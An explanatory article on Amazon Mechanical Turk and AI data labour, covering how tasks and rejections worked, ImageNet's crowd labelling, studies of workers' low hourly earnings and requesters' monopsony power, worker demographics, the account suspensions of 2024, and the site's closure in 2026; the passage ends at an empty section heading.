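# Amazon Mechanical Turk and the study of AI data labour: what research on one marketplace left out

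## What was Amazon Mechanical Turk, and what work do people do for AI?

Amazon Mechanical Turk was a website where businesses and researchers paid people small sums to do tasks that computers did badly, such as naming the objects in a photograph or typing out a recording. Amazon opened it in 2005 and closed it on 30 September 2026. It became the best-known place to buy data work, which is paid human work that produces, labels or checks data for AI systems, or stands in for those systems. Data work is usually called crowdwork or microwork when a client splits it into small pieces and offers them online to a large, open pool of people. Researchers learned much of what they know about data workers from this one site, though a great many data workers never used it.

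The site grew out of an internal Amazon system for handing out work that was easy for people but hard to automate. According to IEEE Spectrum, the system worked so well for Amazon that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, decided to sell it to others. The name, according to Amazon's *FAQs*, comes from a chess-playing machine that the Hungarian nobleman Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited from 1769. Audiences saw a wooden figure in a turban behind a cabinet full of gears, but a human chess master was hidden inside.

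### Where people come into an AI system

In machine learning, the method behind most current AI, a program derives its rules from examples. Often each example must come with the right answer. Developers who want a program to recognise dogs start with a large stock of photographs that people have tagged "dog" or "other". The program then adjusts itself until it can tag new photographs correctly.

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, studied technology companies and platform workers in France in 2017 and 2018. They read the platforms' sales material, collected 908 questionnaires from workers on a French platform called Foule Factory, and interviewed workers, clients and platform owners. They expected to find people making and labelling training data, and through the interviews they found two other kinds of work as well. They call the three functions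 preparation, verification and impersonation.

Preparation is the work done before training, and the standard example is tagging the dog photographs. It also includes creating new data. Many of the French workers had recorded themselves reading short sentences aloud so that a voice assistant could handle a range of voices and accents. Workers often did not know what the task was for. One woman who marked tomatoes and carrots in pictures of salads guessed that it was for a nutrition app. A man who did the same job had no specific idea and assumed it was useful to someone.

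Verification starts once a system is running. A transcriber whom the researchers call J. spent six months listening to clips of people talking to a voice assistant. The users did not know that she was listening to the clips, most of which lasted 3 to 15 seconds. She corrected the mistakes in the assistant's automatic transcript of each clip, and engineers could use her corrections to improve the system.

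In impersonation, a person does the job that customers believe software is doing. The founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up that sold an automated assistant for scheduling meetings by email, answered every request by hand for eight months while they worked out what the software would have to do. In a less innocent case, a former intern described a travel company that advertised recommendations from an algorithm but used no machine learning and sent all of the work to people in Madagascar. Impersonation need not be fraud, however. Tubaro and colleagues count Mechanical Turk itself as an example, since Amazon openly sold it as "artificial artificial intelligence". Amazon first used it to find duplicate entries in its own catalogue.

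The three functions overlap. Once Julie Desk had working software, the company estimated that the software got 80% of cases right. Human operators corrected the rest and approved every reply before it went out. This is verification, but a customer might have struggled to distinguish it from the other two functions.

Tubaro and colleagues argue that AI will always need human workers, because somebody has to check outputs and each new kind of data needs new labels, though some technologists expect software to take over all of this work eventually. Their best evidence is how the tasks had already changed. Once computers had become good at telling a dog from another animal, clients moved on to finer work, such as assigning every pixel of a street scene to a car, a kerb or a pedestrian. Sorting an image into a category cost a cent or two, while pixel-level labelling cost a few dollars an image,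 even with software that drew a rough outline for the worker to correct. This is decent evidence that demand for human work shifts instead of vanishing, at least over the few years they could observe, but it doesn't show that the same people or platforms will keep getting the work.

### One task, from posting to payment

Suppose a company wanted to know which of its 10,000 photographs showed a dog. On Mechanical Turk, the company was a *requester*, the client who posted tasks and paid for them. Amazon describes a project of 10,000 images as becoming 10,000 separate tasks. Each task was called a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, the unit of paid work on the site.

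The requester wrote the instructions, chose the reward, and decided how many different people should answer each question. Amazon set only its own commission. Under Amazon's *Pricing*, this was 20% of the reward, plus another 20% if ten or more people were to do the same HIT, with a minimum of one cent per answer. So if our company offered five cents and wanted three opinions on each photograph, it would pay workers $1,500 and Amazon $300. With ten opinions on each, the workers would get $5,000 and Amazon $2,000. On a one-cent reward, the minimum fee equalled the worker's pay. Workers' hourly earnings were generally low.

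Next, the requester decided who could do the work. It could require workers to live in a certain country, have a minimum number of approved HITs, pass the requester's own test, or hold the "Masters" status that Amazon gave to workers whom its statistical models ranked highly. Workers could not apply for that status. By default, people who did not meet the requirements could still see the HIT but could not accept it. According to *QualificationRequirement*, a page of Amazon's technical documentation, a requester could also hide the HIT from them completely.

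A worker who qualified picked the HIT from a list and accepted it, which started a time limit set by the requester. If time ran out, the HIT went back to the pool for somebody else. A worker who changed their mind could return the HIT without harming their record. Otherwise, they submitted an answer and waited.

The requester then had up to 30 days to approve or reject the answer. If it did neither, the site approved the answer automatically after a delay the requester had chosen. On approval, the worker received the reward and Amazon received its commission. A worker whose answer was rejected received no pay. To reject an answer, the requester only had to send the worker a message of at most 1,024 characters, as Amazon's *RejectAssignment* shows.

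Amazon's documents differed on what counted as a fair reason to reject work. In the *Participation Agreement*, the contract that everyone on the site accepted, requesters promised not to reject work "without good cause". Amazon told workers that requesters might reject answers they believed to be wrong. But its guidance for requesters, *Approving and rejecting work*, recommended rejection only for people who were clearly making no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise someone for an honest misreading or for the requester's own unclear instructions. The contract did not make this advice binding. It stated that Amazon was not a party to the transaction and was not responsible for resolving disputes, so in practice requesters decided for themselves whether they had good cause.

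A worker whose work was rejected could write to the requester through a form on the site, which passed on the worker's name and email address. Amazon warned that a reply might take a few days and that some requesters did not check their messages every day. If the requester agreed it had made a mistake, it could reverse the rejection within 30 days. If it refused or did not reply, the worker could not appeal to Amazon. TurkerView, an independent website, built a tool that helped workers write a formal complaint and attach proof that they had done the task, but the requester still made the decision. The contract gave the requester all rights in the work as soon as the worker performed it, with no exception for work the requester then declined to pay for.

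A rejected answer might lose a worker only five cents, but the damage to their *approval rating* could cost them much more. This was the percentage of a worker's submitted answers that requesters had approved, and Amazon showed it as 100% until the worker had submitted 100 answers. Requesters chose their own minimum rating, and Amazon's *Managing qualification types* uses 95% as its example. A worker with six rejections in exactly 100 submissions would have a rating of 94% and be shut out of every HIT with a 95% minimum. To return to 95%, they would need 20 approvals in a row, all from requesters with lower minimums. A careless or dishonest requester could therefore cut a worker off from other requesters' jobs. Amazon told requesters that most workers "zealously guard" their rating.

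Amazon could also suspend a worker's account without notice and for any reason. The agreement classed workers as independent contractors, with no sick pay, paid holiday or compensation for injury.

### ImageNet

The most famous product of this arrangement is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that shaped a decade of research on computer vision. Fei-Fei Li, then an assistant professor at Princeton, started it because she believed programs would recognise objects better with far more examples to learn from. *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata* (2018) reports that it holds 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy, with "Burmese cat" somewhere below "cat".

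Finding candidate pictures was easier than having people check whether each one showed what it was supposed to. Slides the ImageNet team presented in 2017 include an early estimate of the effort. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures in each, three people checking every picture and a speed of two pictures a second, the job would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years of nonstop work. Li had limited resources, according to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*. The team considered using software for part of the labelling, but the resulting collection could only be as good as the best software of the day, and the team wanted to do better than that.

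About 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled ImageNet through Mechanical Turk between 2007 and 2010, a figure that also appears in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures, a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and picked out the pictures that belonged.

The job suited a marketplace unusually well. It broke into millions of independent questions, so thousands of people could work at once, and they needed no training to recognise a cat. The team did not have to know or trust any particular worker, because it could ask several strangers the same question and count the votes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that, for every category, at least ten people first voted on a sample of the pictures. An algorithm used those votes to work out how much agreement the category required, and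 workers then voted on each remaining picture until it reached that level of confidence. Five people might have to check whether a picture showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer were needed to check whether it showed a cat of any kind.

The team measured accuracy by having a separate group of people check the pictures in 80 categories, taken from all levels of the mammal and vehicle branches. On average, 99.7% of the pictures were correct. That figure accounts for wrong pictures that got in, but not for right ones that the voters threw away. Most people can also recognise mammals and vehicles on sight, so the result is weaker evidence that strangers' votes would work for tasks that call for expertise or on which reasonable people disagree.

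### Market and firm

ImageNet's creators bought their labels on a *marketplace platform*, a website that matches clients with individual contractors. A client posts a task, a stranger accepts it, and the relationship ends when the client pays. A firm, by contrast, recruits data workers, manages them, usually gives them employment contracts, and sells the client a finished service. Some of these firms run online, as *firm-like platforms*, and others are ordinary outsourcing companies with offices and staff. Many businesses combine the two models. The German company Clickworker, for instance, runs a marketplace and also manages whole projects for larger clients. Most of the rules just described, from the open pool of workers to the approval rating, apply to marketplaces rather than firms.

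### The closure

Amazon shut Mechanical Turk down in two steps. It stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026, when a banner above the contract read, "Existing users will not be impacted by this change." By 25 August, Amazon had posted a new banner saying that the whole site would close on 30 September.

Krystal Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner announcing the closure, and that the news spread through workers' groups and forums. Amazon's bulk email followed on 27 August, thanking people for their contributions and urging them to update their payment details. Kauffman had worked full-time on the site and later became an organiser with Turkopticon, a workers' advocacy group, so she was well placed to see how the news spread, but she is not a neutral observer.

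The site closed permanently on the announced date. According to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject pending work, after which the site would approve it automatically. Workers at first had until the same day to check their payment settings, but Amazon later gave them another month.

Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure, and the banner mentioned only "an assessment". News reports offered their own explanations, chiefly that AI can now do many of the simple tasks the site was built for. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, pointed to years of low investment by Amazon and to workers leaving for competing platforms. Both explanations are plausible, but Amazon has not confirmed either. The closure is poor evidence that data work is ending. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports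 that the market for labelled data has grown, and that newer companies now sell selected workforces and expert labelling, whereas Mechanical Turk sold tasks at a few cents each.

Amazon also has not said how many people were still working on the site when it closed. Its documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but The Next Web notes that this count was not recent.

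## How much did Mechanical Turk workers earn, and why so little?

In the mid-2010s, a typical Mechanical Turk worker earned about $2 an hour, according to logs that researchers collected from workers' browsers. Surveys from the same period give higher figures for workers in the United States, around $5 or $6 an hour, still below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Wages were low partly because rewards were small and partly because workers spent a lot of time on unpaid activities. Economists have also found that requesters who offered less lost surprisingly few workers.

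### Turning pay per task into pay per hour

Mechanical Turk paid by the task, so researchers had to work out hourly wages for themselves. The wage that matters to a worker is:

hourly wage = approved pay ÷ all time spent

The time includes searching for tasks, doing tasks that a requester later rejects, and starting tasks that the worker then abandons.

Suppose a worker finishes 20 tasks at 20 cents each in 48 minutes, which would pay $4.00, or $5.00 an hour. But one requester rejects an answer, which reduces the pay to $3.80. The worker also spent 10 minutes looking through the list of tasks and 14 minutes on a survey that crashed before the end, so the $3.80 covers 72 minutes, or $3.17 an hour. Most of the drop comes from the 24 unpaid minutes, since the rejection alone would have lowered the wage only to $4.75 an hour.

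### What the logs recorded

Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, measured both pay and time for 2,676 workers who had chosen to install Crowd Workers, a browser plugin that showed them the hourly rate of tasks. The plugin also logged when they accepted each task and when they submitted it or gave it back. It recorded 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017, mostly from the end of 2015 to the end of 2016.

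Working time was hard to measure. The simplest method is to count the minutes from accepting a task to submitting it. However, many workers accepted several tasks at once, so that nobody else could take them, and then did them one by one. The simple method counts the waiting time as work, which makes the wage look too low, but it also leaves out the gaps between tasks, which makes the wage look too high. Hara and colleagues therefore tried two other methods. One merged overlapping tasks into a single stretch, and the other also added any gap of less than a minute.

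The choice of method made little difference to the typical wage. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour by the simple method, $2.11 with overlaps merged, and $1.99 with short gaps added. The means were higher, between $3.13 and $3.48, because a few workers earned far more than the rest. Only 111 workers, about 4%, averaged more than $7.25 an hour. Half of them had 12 tasks or fewer on record, so some may have found a few well-paid tasks rather than mastered the site.

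The logs also show roughly where the unpaid time went. Workers returned about 13% of the tasks they accepted and received nothing for them. By the simple method, these tasks took up 45,778 of the 143,981 recorded hours, or nearly a third. Hara and colleagues conclude that returned tasks lowered wages more than searching or rejections did.

The order is probably right, but the number of hours looks too high. Half of the returned tasks lasted less than half a minute, while the average was over six minutes, so a small number of very long tasks must account for most of the time. Merging the overlaps also cut total working time from 143,981 hours to 98,427. Some of the "lost" hours therefore probably came from tasks that workers reserved, left open while doing other work, and then returned. The logs don't show why workers returned tasks.

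The figure for searching, by contrast, is too low. It includes only gaps of less than a minute, which added up to about 4,600 hours. A worker who spent five minutes looking for a decent task was counted as having stopped work.

Workers lost very little pay directly to rejection. The plugin captured the requester's decision for about 30% of tasks, and requesters had rejected only 0.6% of those. The wage calculation treats rejected tasks as paid, which hardly matters at this rate. Hara and colleagues suggest that rejections may have been rare because workers returned doubtful tasks to protect their approval ratings. If so, workers spent some time avoiding rejection, which appears in the logs as time on returned tasks.

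Hara and colleagues also write that ignoring unpaid work would raise the median wage to $3.18 and the mean to $6.19. But these are averages over stretches of work, while the $2 figure is for workers. A few busy workers did many of the well-paid tasks, so the typical worker would not have earned $3.18 even without any unpaid work.

### How the average requester could pay $11.58

The same logs show that the average requester paid $11.58 an hour, while the median worker earned about $2. The two figures can differ this much because the requester average counts each requester once, whether it posted one task or hundreds of thousands.

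In a hypothetical marketplace with ten requesters, nine post one task each and pay $12 an hour. The tenth posts 991 tasks of the same length and pays $2 an hour. The average requester pays $11 an hour, but the average task pays about $2.09 an hour, and a worker who picks tasks at random will nearly always work for the tenth requester.

Task posting on Mechanical Turk was similarly lopsided. The median requester in the logs had posted six tasks, while one had posted 405,709. Median pay among requesters was $4.57 an hour, much less than the average. The requester pay calculation also excludes time spent on returned tasks, which made up a large part of workers' unpaid time.

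The high-volume work was often transcription. Typing out data paid a median of $1.24 an hour and typing out text from images paid $1.13, and there were hundreds of thousands of these tasks. Evaluating videos paid $10.30, but there were only about 50,000 video tasks.

Workers could try to earn more by choosing tasks carefully. On average, one-cent tasks paid about $2.06 an hour and one-dollar tasks about $8.84, so larger rewards usually more than made up for the extra time. But some one-cent tasks took only a few seconds and paid well, and workers could not easily tell which ones before starting. Tasks that required a qualification paid a median of $2.63 an hour, hardly more than the $2.45 for open tasks. Roughly a quarter of requesters paid above $7.25 an hour, but most of those had posted fewer than ten tasks, so there was too little well-paid work for everyone.

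### Surveys and pooled estimates

*Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work* (Berg, Furrer and Harmon, 2018) reports on two surveys by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. In 2015 and 2017, the ILO asked 3,500 workers in 75 countries on five English-language platforms what they earned in a typical week and how many paid and unpaid hours they worked. In 2017, the average worker earned $4.43 per hour of paid work, or $3.31 per hour counting unpaid time. Workers spent about 20 minutes on unpaid work for every paid hour.

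The medians were lower still. These are the figures from Berg and colleagues for 2017, in US dollars per hour:

| Platform | Median, paid time only | Median, paid and unpaid time |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, US workers | 7.50 | 5.63 |
| Mechanical Turk, Indian workers | 2.14 | 1.67 |
| Prolific | 4.55 | 3.56 |
| Clickworker | 3.19 | 2.13 |
| CrowdFlower | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Microworkers | 1.60 | 1.01 |
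| All five platforms | 3.00 | 2.16 |

Americans on Mechanical Turk were the best-paid group, and their median had risen from $4.66 in 2015. But 64% of them still earned less than $7.25 an hour in 2017, counting unpaid time. Indian workers on the same site earned less than a third as much as the Americans, partly because requesters often reserved better-paid tasks, such as writing, for people in the United States. A dollar also bought more in India, and the two medians were almost equal once adjusted for local prices.

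In 2015, women generally earned 18% to 38% less than men, depending on the platform. Much of this gap disappeared when researchers compared people with similar education, experience and location, but among Americans on Mechanical Turk, women still earned 11% less.

Prolific, a platform for research surveys, shows how unpaid time can undo a promise about pay. It asked researchers to pay at least $6.50 an hour, but only for time spent on the survey itself. Workers were not paid for finding surveys or answering screening questions to see whether they qualified. It is unclear how much time this took. Prolific workers in the ILO survey reported 14 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, while most of those in a smaller survey by the German union IG Metall reported more than an hour. People seem to find it very hard to estimate how long they spend looking for work.

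A 2022 meta-analysis pooled 105 average wages from 22 studies, covering 22 platforms between 2009 and 2020. In 2021 dollars, average pay for microtasks was between $3.78 and $5.55 an hour, depending on how much weight each study received and whether unpaid time counted. Counting unpaid time lowered the hourly wage by about a quarter, close to the ILO's result. This agreement is weaker support than independent data would give, because the pool included both the ILO's data and the browser logs. About two-thirds of the pooled wages were for US workers. The pool covered only online platforms, so it doesn't measure pay in outsourcing firms or in data work as a whole.

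### Why the estimates differ

The estimates all show that most workers earned little, but they vary considerably. In the logs, 4% of workers earned more than $7.25 an hour, compared with 36% of Americans on Mechanical Turk in the ILO's 2017 survey.

Where the workers lived could be part of the explanation. The plugin did not record their location, so the logs may mix Americans with much lower-paid workers elsewhere. But Berg and colleagues cite figures showing that about 75% of Mechanical Turk workers were in the United States in 2017. If 36% of those Americans earned more than the minimum wage, at least a quarter of all workers did. Location can explain the gap only if the plugin's users were very unlike the site's other workers.

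Experience probably matters more. The median worker in the logs had about six hours of work on record, so many were casual users or beginners. The ILO asked about a typical week, a question that suits people who work regularly. Its respondents also answered from memory and may have remembered good weeks better than bad ones. The logs avoid this problem, but they measure time more crudely, and Hara and colleagues warn that the most experienced workers may not have wanted the plugin.

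The $2 estimate is probably closer to what the typical person who tried the site earned, and the ILO's estimate may be closer for an American who used it every week. The figure also depends on the type of average and on whether unpaid time is counted. The ILO's 2017 data give a mean of $4.43 for paid time and a median of $2.16 for all time.

### Why requesters did not have to pay more

Pay was low partly because workers wanted more work than there was. In the ILO's 2017 survey, 88% said they would like to do more crowdwork, and the most common reason for not doing more was a shortage of tasks. Workers also had no minimum wage, because the platforms treated them as independent contractors.

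Still, Mechanical Turk had thousands of requesters, and workers could switch between them with a click. Economists would normally expect competition between requesters to push pay up towards what the work is worth. Workers would leave a requester that offered too little, and its tasks would go undone.

This does not happen when buyers have *monopsony power*, the ability to pay less without losing many workers. The word originally suggested a market with a single buyer, but economists now apply it to markets with many buyers too (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026, *Monopsony Makes it Big*). They measure this power by the labour supply elasticity, *e*, which is the percentage change in the number of workers an employer attracts when it alone changes its pay by 1%. If *e* is 2, an employer that cuts pay by 10% loses about 20% of its workers. In a perfectly competitive market *e* is infinite, because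 any pay cut would drive every worker away. Most estimates for labour markets in general lie between 1 and 4.

*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) found that the elasticity of labour supply to a requester on Mechanical Turk was around 0.1. A requester that cut its pay by 10% would have lost only about 1% of its workers.

The economists first examined a huge collection of task listings from January 2014 to August 2017. Requesters usually posted tasks in batches, and the economists looked at how long each batch took to disappear from the site. If workers cared a lot about pay, better-paid batches should have disappeared much faster. In the raw data, they lasted slightly longer. But this comparison is not fair, because better-paid tasks may also have been harder or less pleasant.

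To make the comparison fairer, the economists trained a program to predict how much a batch would pay and how long it would last from details such as its title, description, size and time limit. They found that batches that paid more than predicted also disappeared sooner than predicted, but only slightly. In the working-paper version, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) report that 10% more pay went with about 0.8% less time on the site, which makes *e* about 0.08. The method works only if the program accounted for everything important about the tasks, and nobody can be certain that it did.

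Their second source was a set of five experiments in which researchers had varied pay at random, which avoids this problem. In one, the researchers took 1,800 workers who had agreed to hear about future jobs, split them into three groups of 600, and offered each group the same task, judging whether a product review was positive or negative. One group was offered three cents, another four and the last five, and no group could see the others' offers. At three cents 357 people accepted, at four cents 351, and at five cents 371, so raising pay by two-thirds brought in only 4% more workers.

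A difference of two cents may be too small for workers to care about, but an experiment that compared 50 cents with $1.50 also gave an *e* of about 0.05. In another, which asked people to think of uses for a brick, 52% accepted for no pay and 69% for 25 cents. Two more experiments offered extra work to people who had already done a task, and gave values of about 0.05 and 0.23. The average across all five, giving more weight to the more precise results, was 0.14.

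Some of the experiments were too small to rule out an elasticity of zero, but none produced an estimate near 1, and an analysis of the listings produced a similar estimate by a different method. This is strong evidence that a single requester's pay had little effect on how many workers it attracted, at least in the short run. The evidence is weaker for the long run, because a requester that paid well for years might have built up a loyal following, which an experiment with a one-off task would miss.

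Suresh Naidu, one of the economists, suggested three reasons for the low elasticity in an interview for Good Authority's *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren’t* (2018). About 10% of requesters posted nearly all the tasks, so workers had less choice than you would expect from the number of requesters. Workers also liked different kinds of tasks, and some would stick with one they enjoyed even if it paid a little less. Finally, the site's crude search tools did not let workers sort tasks by hourly pay, so a requester with a better offer had trouble getting noticed.

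### From elasticity to wages

A low elasticity gives a requester a reason to pay very little. Suppose a finished task is worth *p* to the requester, who offers a reward of *w*. The requester gains *p* − *w* on each task. The number of workers who accept is proportional to *w* raised to the power *e*, so the requester's total gain is proportional to:

(*p* − *w*) × *w*^*e*

A higher reward attracts more workers but leaves less gain on each task. The best reward for the requester is the point where these two effects balance. Setting the derivative to zero gives *e*(*p* − *w*) = *w*, and therefore:

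*w* = *e* / (1 + *e*) × *p*

Economists call *p* the worker's marginal product, the value that one more piece of work adds. When *e* is 0.1, the fraction is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, so a requester would offer about nine cents for a task worth a dollar. With the experiments' average of 0.14, the offer would be 12 cents, and with an elasticity of 2, which is typical of other labour markets, it would be 67 cents. The working paper puts workers' pay at "less than 20%" of their productivity. That figure comes from a slightly different model, which adds the elasticity for taking a first task to the elasticity for continuing with more.

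The 9% is a prediction, since Dube and colleagues had no data on what the tasks were worth to requesters. If it is right, an hour of work that cost $2 was worth about $22 to the requester. That may be true of some tasks, but the prediction depends on several assumptions.

The model in the published article's appendix, *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018), assumes that the requester offers everyone the same reward, which workers can only accept or reject. This fits Mechanical Turk well. The model also assumes that *e* is the same at every level of pay, which is harder to check because the experiments covered only a limited range of rewards. Finally, it assumes that requesters are in a hurry. A patient requester could pay even less, since a task that nobody takes today can still be taken tomorrow.

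The formula also holds only if requesters use all the power they have. Caldwell and colleagues stress that an employer can have monopsony power without fully using it. A requester might pay more because it expects better work in return or thinks very low pay is unfair. Among six types of task, those with a higher elasticity tended to pay more for the time allowed, as the formula predicts, which is some evidence that requesters did use their power. But six is a small sample, and the elasticities ranged only from about 0.04 to 0.12.

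The 9% figure is much less certain than the low elasticity it is based on. But even if the true share were several times higher, many requesters could have paid much more and still gained from every task.

Online workers do not always have low bargaining power. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) studied job openings from 2008 to 2010 on a different marketplace, where workers proposed their own hourly rates and buyers chose among them. Each hour of work created an estimated surplus of about $4.24, the combined gain to worker and buyer over not making the deal. Workers received about 46% of it. On the assumptions behind the 9% figure, Mechanical Turk workers would have received about 8%.

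## Who were the Mechanical Turk workers, and how did they deal with the platform's rules?

A few dollars an hour mattered more to some workers than to others. In the mid-2010s, about three-quarters of Mechanical Turk workers lived in the United States and most of the others in India. Most of the Americans used the site to top up other income, but in one large survey a quarter of them relied on it for most or all of their income. For them, repeated rejections or a suspended account could mean missing a rent payment. Amazon offered little help with rejections or suspensions, so workers warned one another about bad requesters, shared good tasks and eventually organised.

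### A workforce that changed with Amazon's rules

Amazon did not publish details about its workers, so researchers posted surveys as HITs and paid people to answer them. *Who are the Crowdworkers?* (Ross, Irani and colleagues, 2010) combined four surveys the team ran in 2009 with two from 2008 by Panos Ipeirotis of New York University. The share of respondents living in India rose from 5% in November 2008 to 36% a year later. By February 2010, Indians outnumbered Americans by 46% to 39%, according to *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* (Silberman, Irani and Ross, 2010).

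The main reason was probably that Amazon changed how it paid people. Workers without an American bank account could collect their earnings only as Amazon gift cards, until Amazon began paying Indian workers in rupees. Ipeirotis, in *The New Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (2010), also points to the recession, which left many people at home looking for cash.

The Indian newcomers were younger than the American workers and more likely to be men. In November 2009, their average age was 26, compared with 35 for the Americans, and two-thirds of them were men, while nearly two-thirds of the Americans were women. About 27% of the Indians said they sometimes or always needed the money to make basic ends meet, compared with 14% of the Americans. These surveys reached only people who chose to answer them, and nobody could check the answers, but these limitations seem unlikely to explain a sevenfold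 rise in the Indian share.

The share of American workers later rose again. Amazon restricted registration from abroad in 2012, and by early 2016 about 80% of workers who answered Ipeirotis's continuing survey were American. The mix of countries therefore reflects Amazon's payment and registration rules more than it reflects who does data work in general.

For *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study*, the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 3,370 American workers through the site in February 2016. They were younger and better educated than employed adults overall: 88% were under 50, compared with 66%, and 51% had a college degree, compared with 36%. Over half said the site provided "very little" of their income, while 25% got most or all of their income from it. This second group was poorer and less likely to have a degree, but earned about the same per hour as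 the other workers.

### Counting people who come and go

Amazon's figure of 500,000 workers did not show how many people used the site. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, estimated that number with a method ecologists use to count wild animals. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them and releases them. If a fifth of the next catch are marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

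The researchers "caught" workers with a five-cent survey. They posted a new one every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017. Each survey took one person, and nobody could answer more than once in 30 days. In April 2015, 2,812 people answered. In June, 2,828 did, including 593 who had also answered in April. The simplest estimate of the population *N* is:

*N* = (2,812 × 2,828) ÷ 593 ≈ 13,410

This formula assumes that nobody leaves between the two catches. But the longer the gap between two months, the fewer people appeared in both. From the rate at which the overlap shrank, Difallah and colleagues calculated that half the workers left about every 404 days. Allowing for these departures, they estimated an average population of about 12,000.

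The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer, and this assumption turned out to matter far more. Imagine a site with 1,000 regulars, who each have a 50% chance of answering in a given month, and 9,000 occasional workers, who each have a 1% chance. About 590 people answer each month, and about 251 answer in both months, nearly all of them regulars. The formula gives a population of about 1,400, which mostly reflects the regulars, when the true number is 10,000.

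To correct for this, the researchers looked at how often each person appeared over the 28 months. If everyone had been equally likely to answer, most people would have appeared about seven times. In fact, a great many appeared once and a few appeared nearly every month. The researchers fitted a curve to this pattern, and it implied that about 78% of workers had never answered at all. The 39,461 people they had seen were therefore only 22% of the total:

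*N* = 39,461 ÷ (1 − 0.7793) ≈ 178,800

This estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve, because it adds more than three unseen workers for every one who answered. Another method gave 125,000 to 130,000, and a third gave a minimum of 97,579. A total of at least about 100,000 is fairly safe, but the exact figure is uncertain. The total includes everyone who was on the site at some point in the 28 months. If the site stayed about the same size while half of its workers left every 404 days, the number at any one time was closer to 70,000, by a rough calculation.

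Difallah and colleagues also estimate that about 2,450 workers were available at any given moment. They calculated this by multiplying 178,800 workers by the average chance of answering the survey in a given month. Because they posted only about 2,900 surveys a month, the result mostly reflects how many surveys they posted, not how many people were online.

*The Average Laboratory Samples a Population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers* (Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues, 2015) gives a much smaller estimate. Difallah and colleagues call it an underestimate because it treats most workers as equally likely to take part. It is far too low as a count of everyone on the site, but a laboratory that posts occasional studies will mostly recruit regular workers, so it could still run out of new participants long before reaching 100,000.

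In the raw data, 75% of workers were in the United States and 16% in India, followed by Canada at 1.1%. Indian workers were more likely to answer the survey, and after correcting for this the researchers put India's share at 10% to 14%. The American share of respondents also varied by time of day, falling from about 90% at midnight UTC to 45% at 10 a.m.

### Why a few rejections could do so much damage

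Irani and Silberman (2013), in *Turkopticon*, asked workers what they would put in a "Workers' Bill of Rights". Of the 67 who replied, 35 said that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. The question invited complaints, and the sample was small. In the browser logs, requesters rejected only 0.6% of tasks. Both findings can be right if rejections were rare for most workers but sometimes came in large batches.

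Workers called these batches "mass rejections". Sherry Stanley, a worker in West Virginia, did about 80 simple HITs for one requester and later found that it had rejected all of them. She wrote to the requester and to Amazon, but neither replied.

Such a batch did the most harm to newer workers, who might have to rebuild their ratings on the worst-paid tasks. After 80 rejections, the rating of someone with 1,000 approved tasks and no earlier rejections would drop from 100% to 92.6%, while someone with 100,000 approved tasks would still have a rating of 99.9%.

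Requesters had little reason to reconsider a rejection. Dahn Tamir, who posted work on a large scale, told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid. The head of a crowdsourcing start-up said that his team might fix the software that judged the answers after many complaints about a task, but rarely reversed earlier rejections. Any marketplace for tasks worth a few cents will have this problem with individual appeals, but Amazon chose to let requesters keep rejected work without paying, and to let one requester's decision affect a worker's chances with all the others.

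### The suspensions of 2024

A suspended worker lost all income from the site at once. From 16 May 2024, some American workers were told that Amazon had suspended their payment accounts and that they could not use Mechanical Turk until the accounts were in good standing. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* (2024) reports that a much larger wave followed in late August. Turkopticon, the workers' organisation, posted a form on 25 August to count the cases and had 305 reports by the end of the first week of September. Turkopticon had confirmed only 146 reinstatements when the article appeared.

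Workers said that Amazon's customer service departments passed them back and forth. Some staff told them to open a new account, but they would have lost all the qualifications they had earned, and one worker said it broke Amazon's own rules. Two people who followed this advice were then banned. Suspended workers could still use the same payment methods to shop on Amazon. A 68-year-old man told Turkopticon that he could not buy food or pay his rent.

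Amazon said the problem had affected "a relatively small subset" of workers and that it had fixed it for all of them. It disputed Turkopticon's reinstatement figures and the May start date, but declined to explain the timeline. Turkopticon's count covers only people who knew about the form and reported their own cases, so it does not measure how many workers lost access. The cause also remains unclear. Workers suspected a fault in the payment system because they could find no task or bank that the suspended accounts had in common.

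An earlier wave of suspensions, in January 2024, had a clearer cause. Krystal Kauffman, Turkopticon's lead organiser, said that two weeks of correspondence with Amazon had failed to identify the problem, but that a group of workers traced it to a particular task within half an hour of meeting. Krista Pawloski, another organiser, was among those suspended, despite having completed nearly a million HITs since 2008 with only about 140 rejections. She did hardly any work on the site afterwards.

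### From reviews to organising

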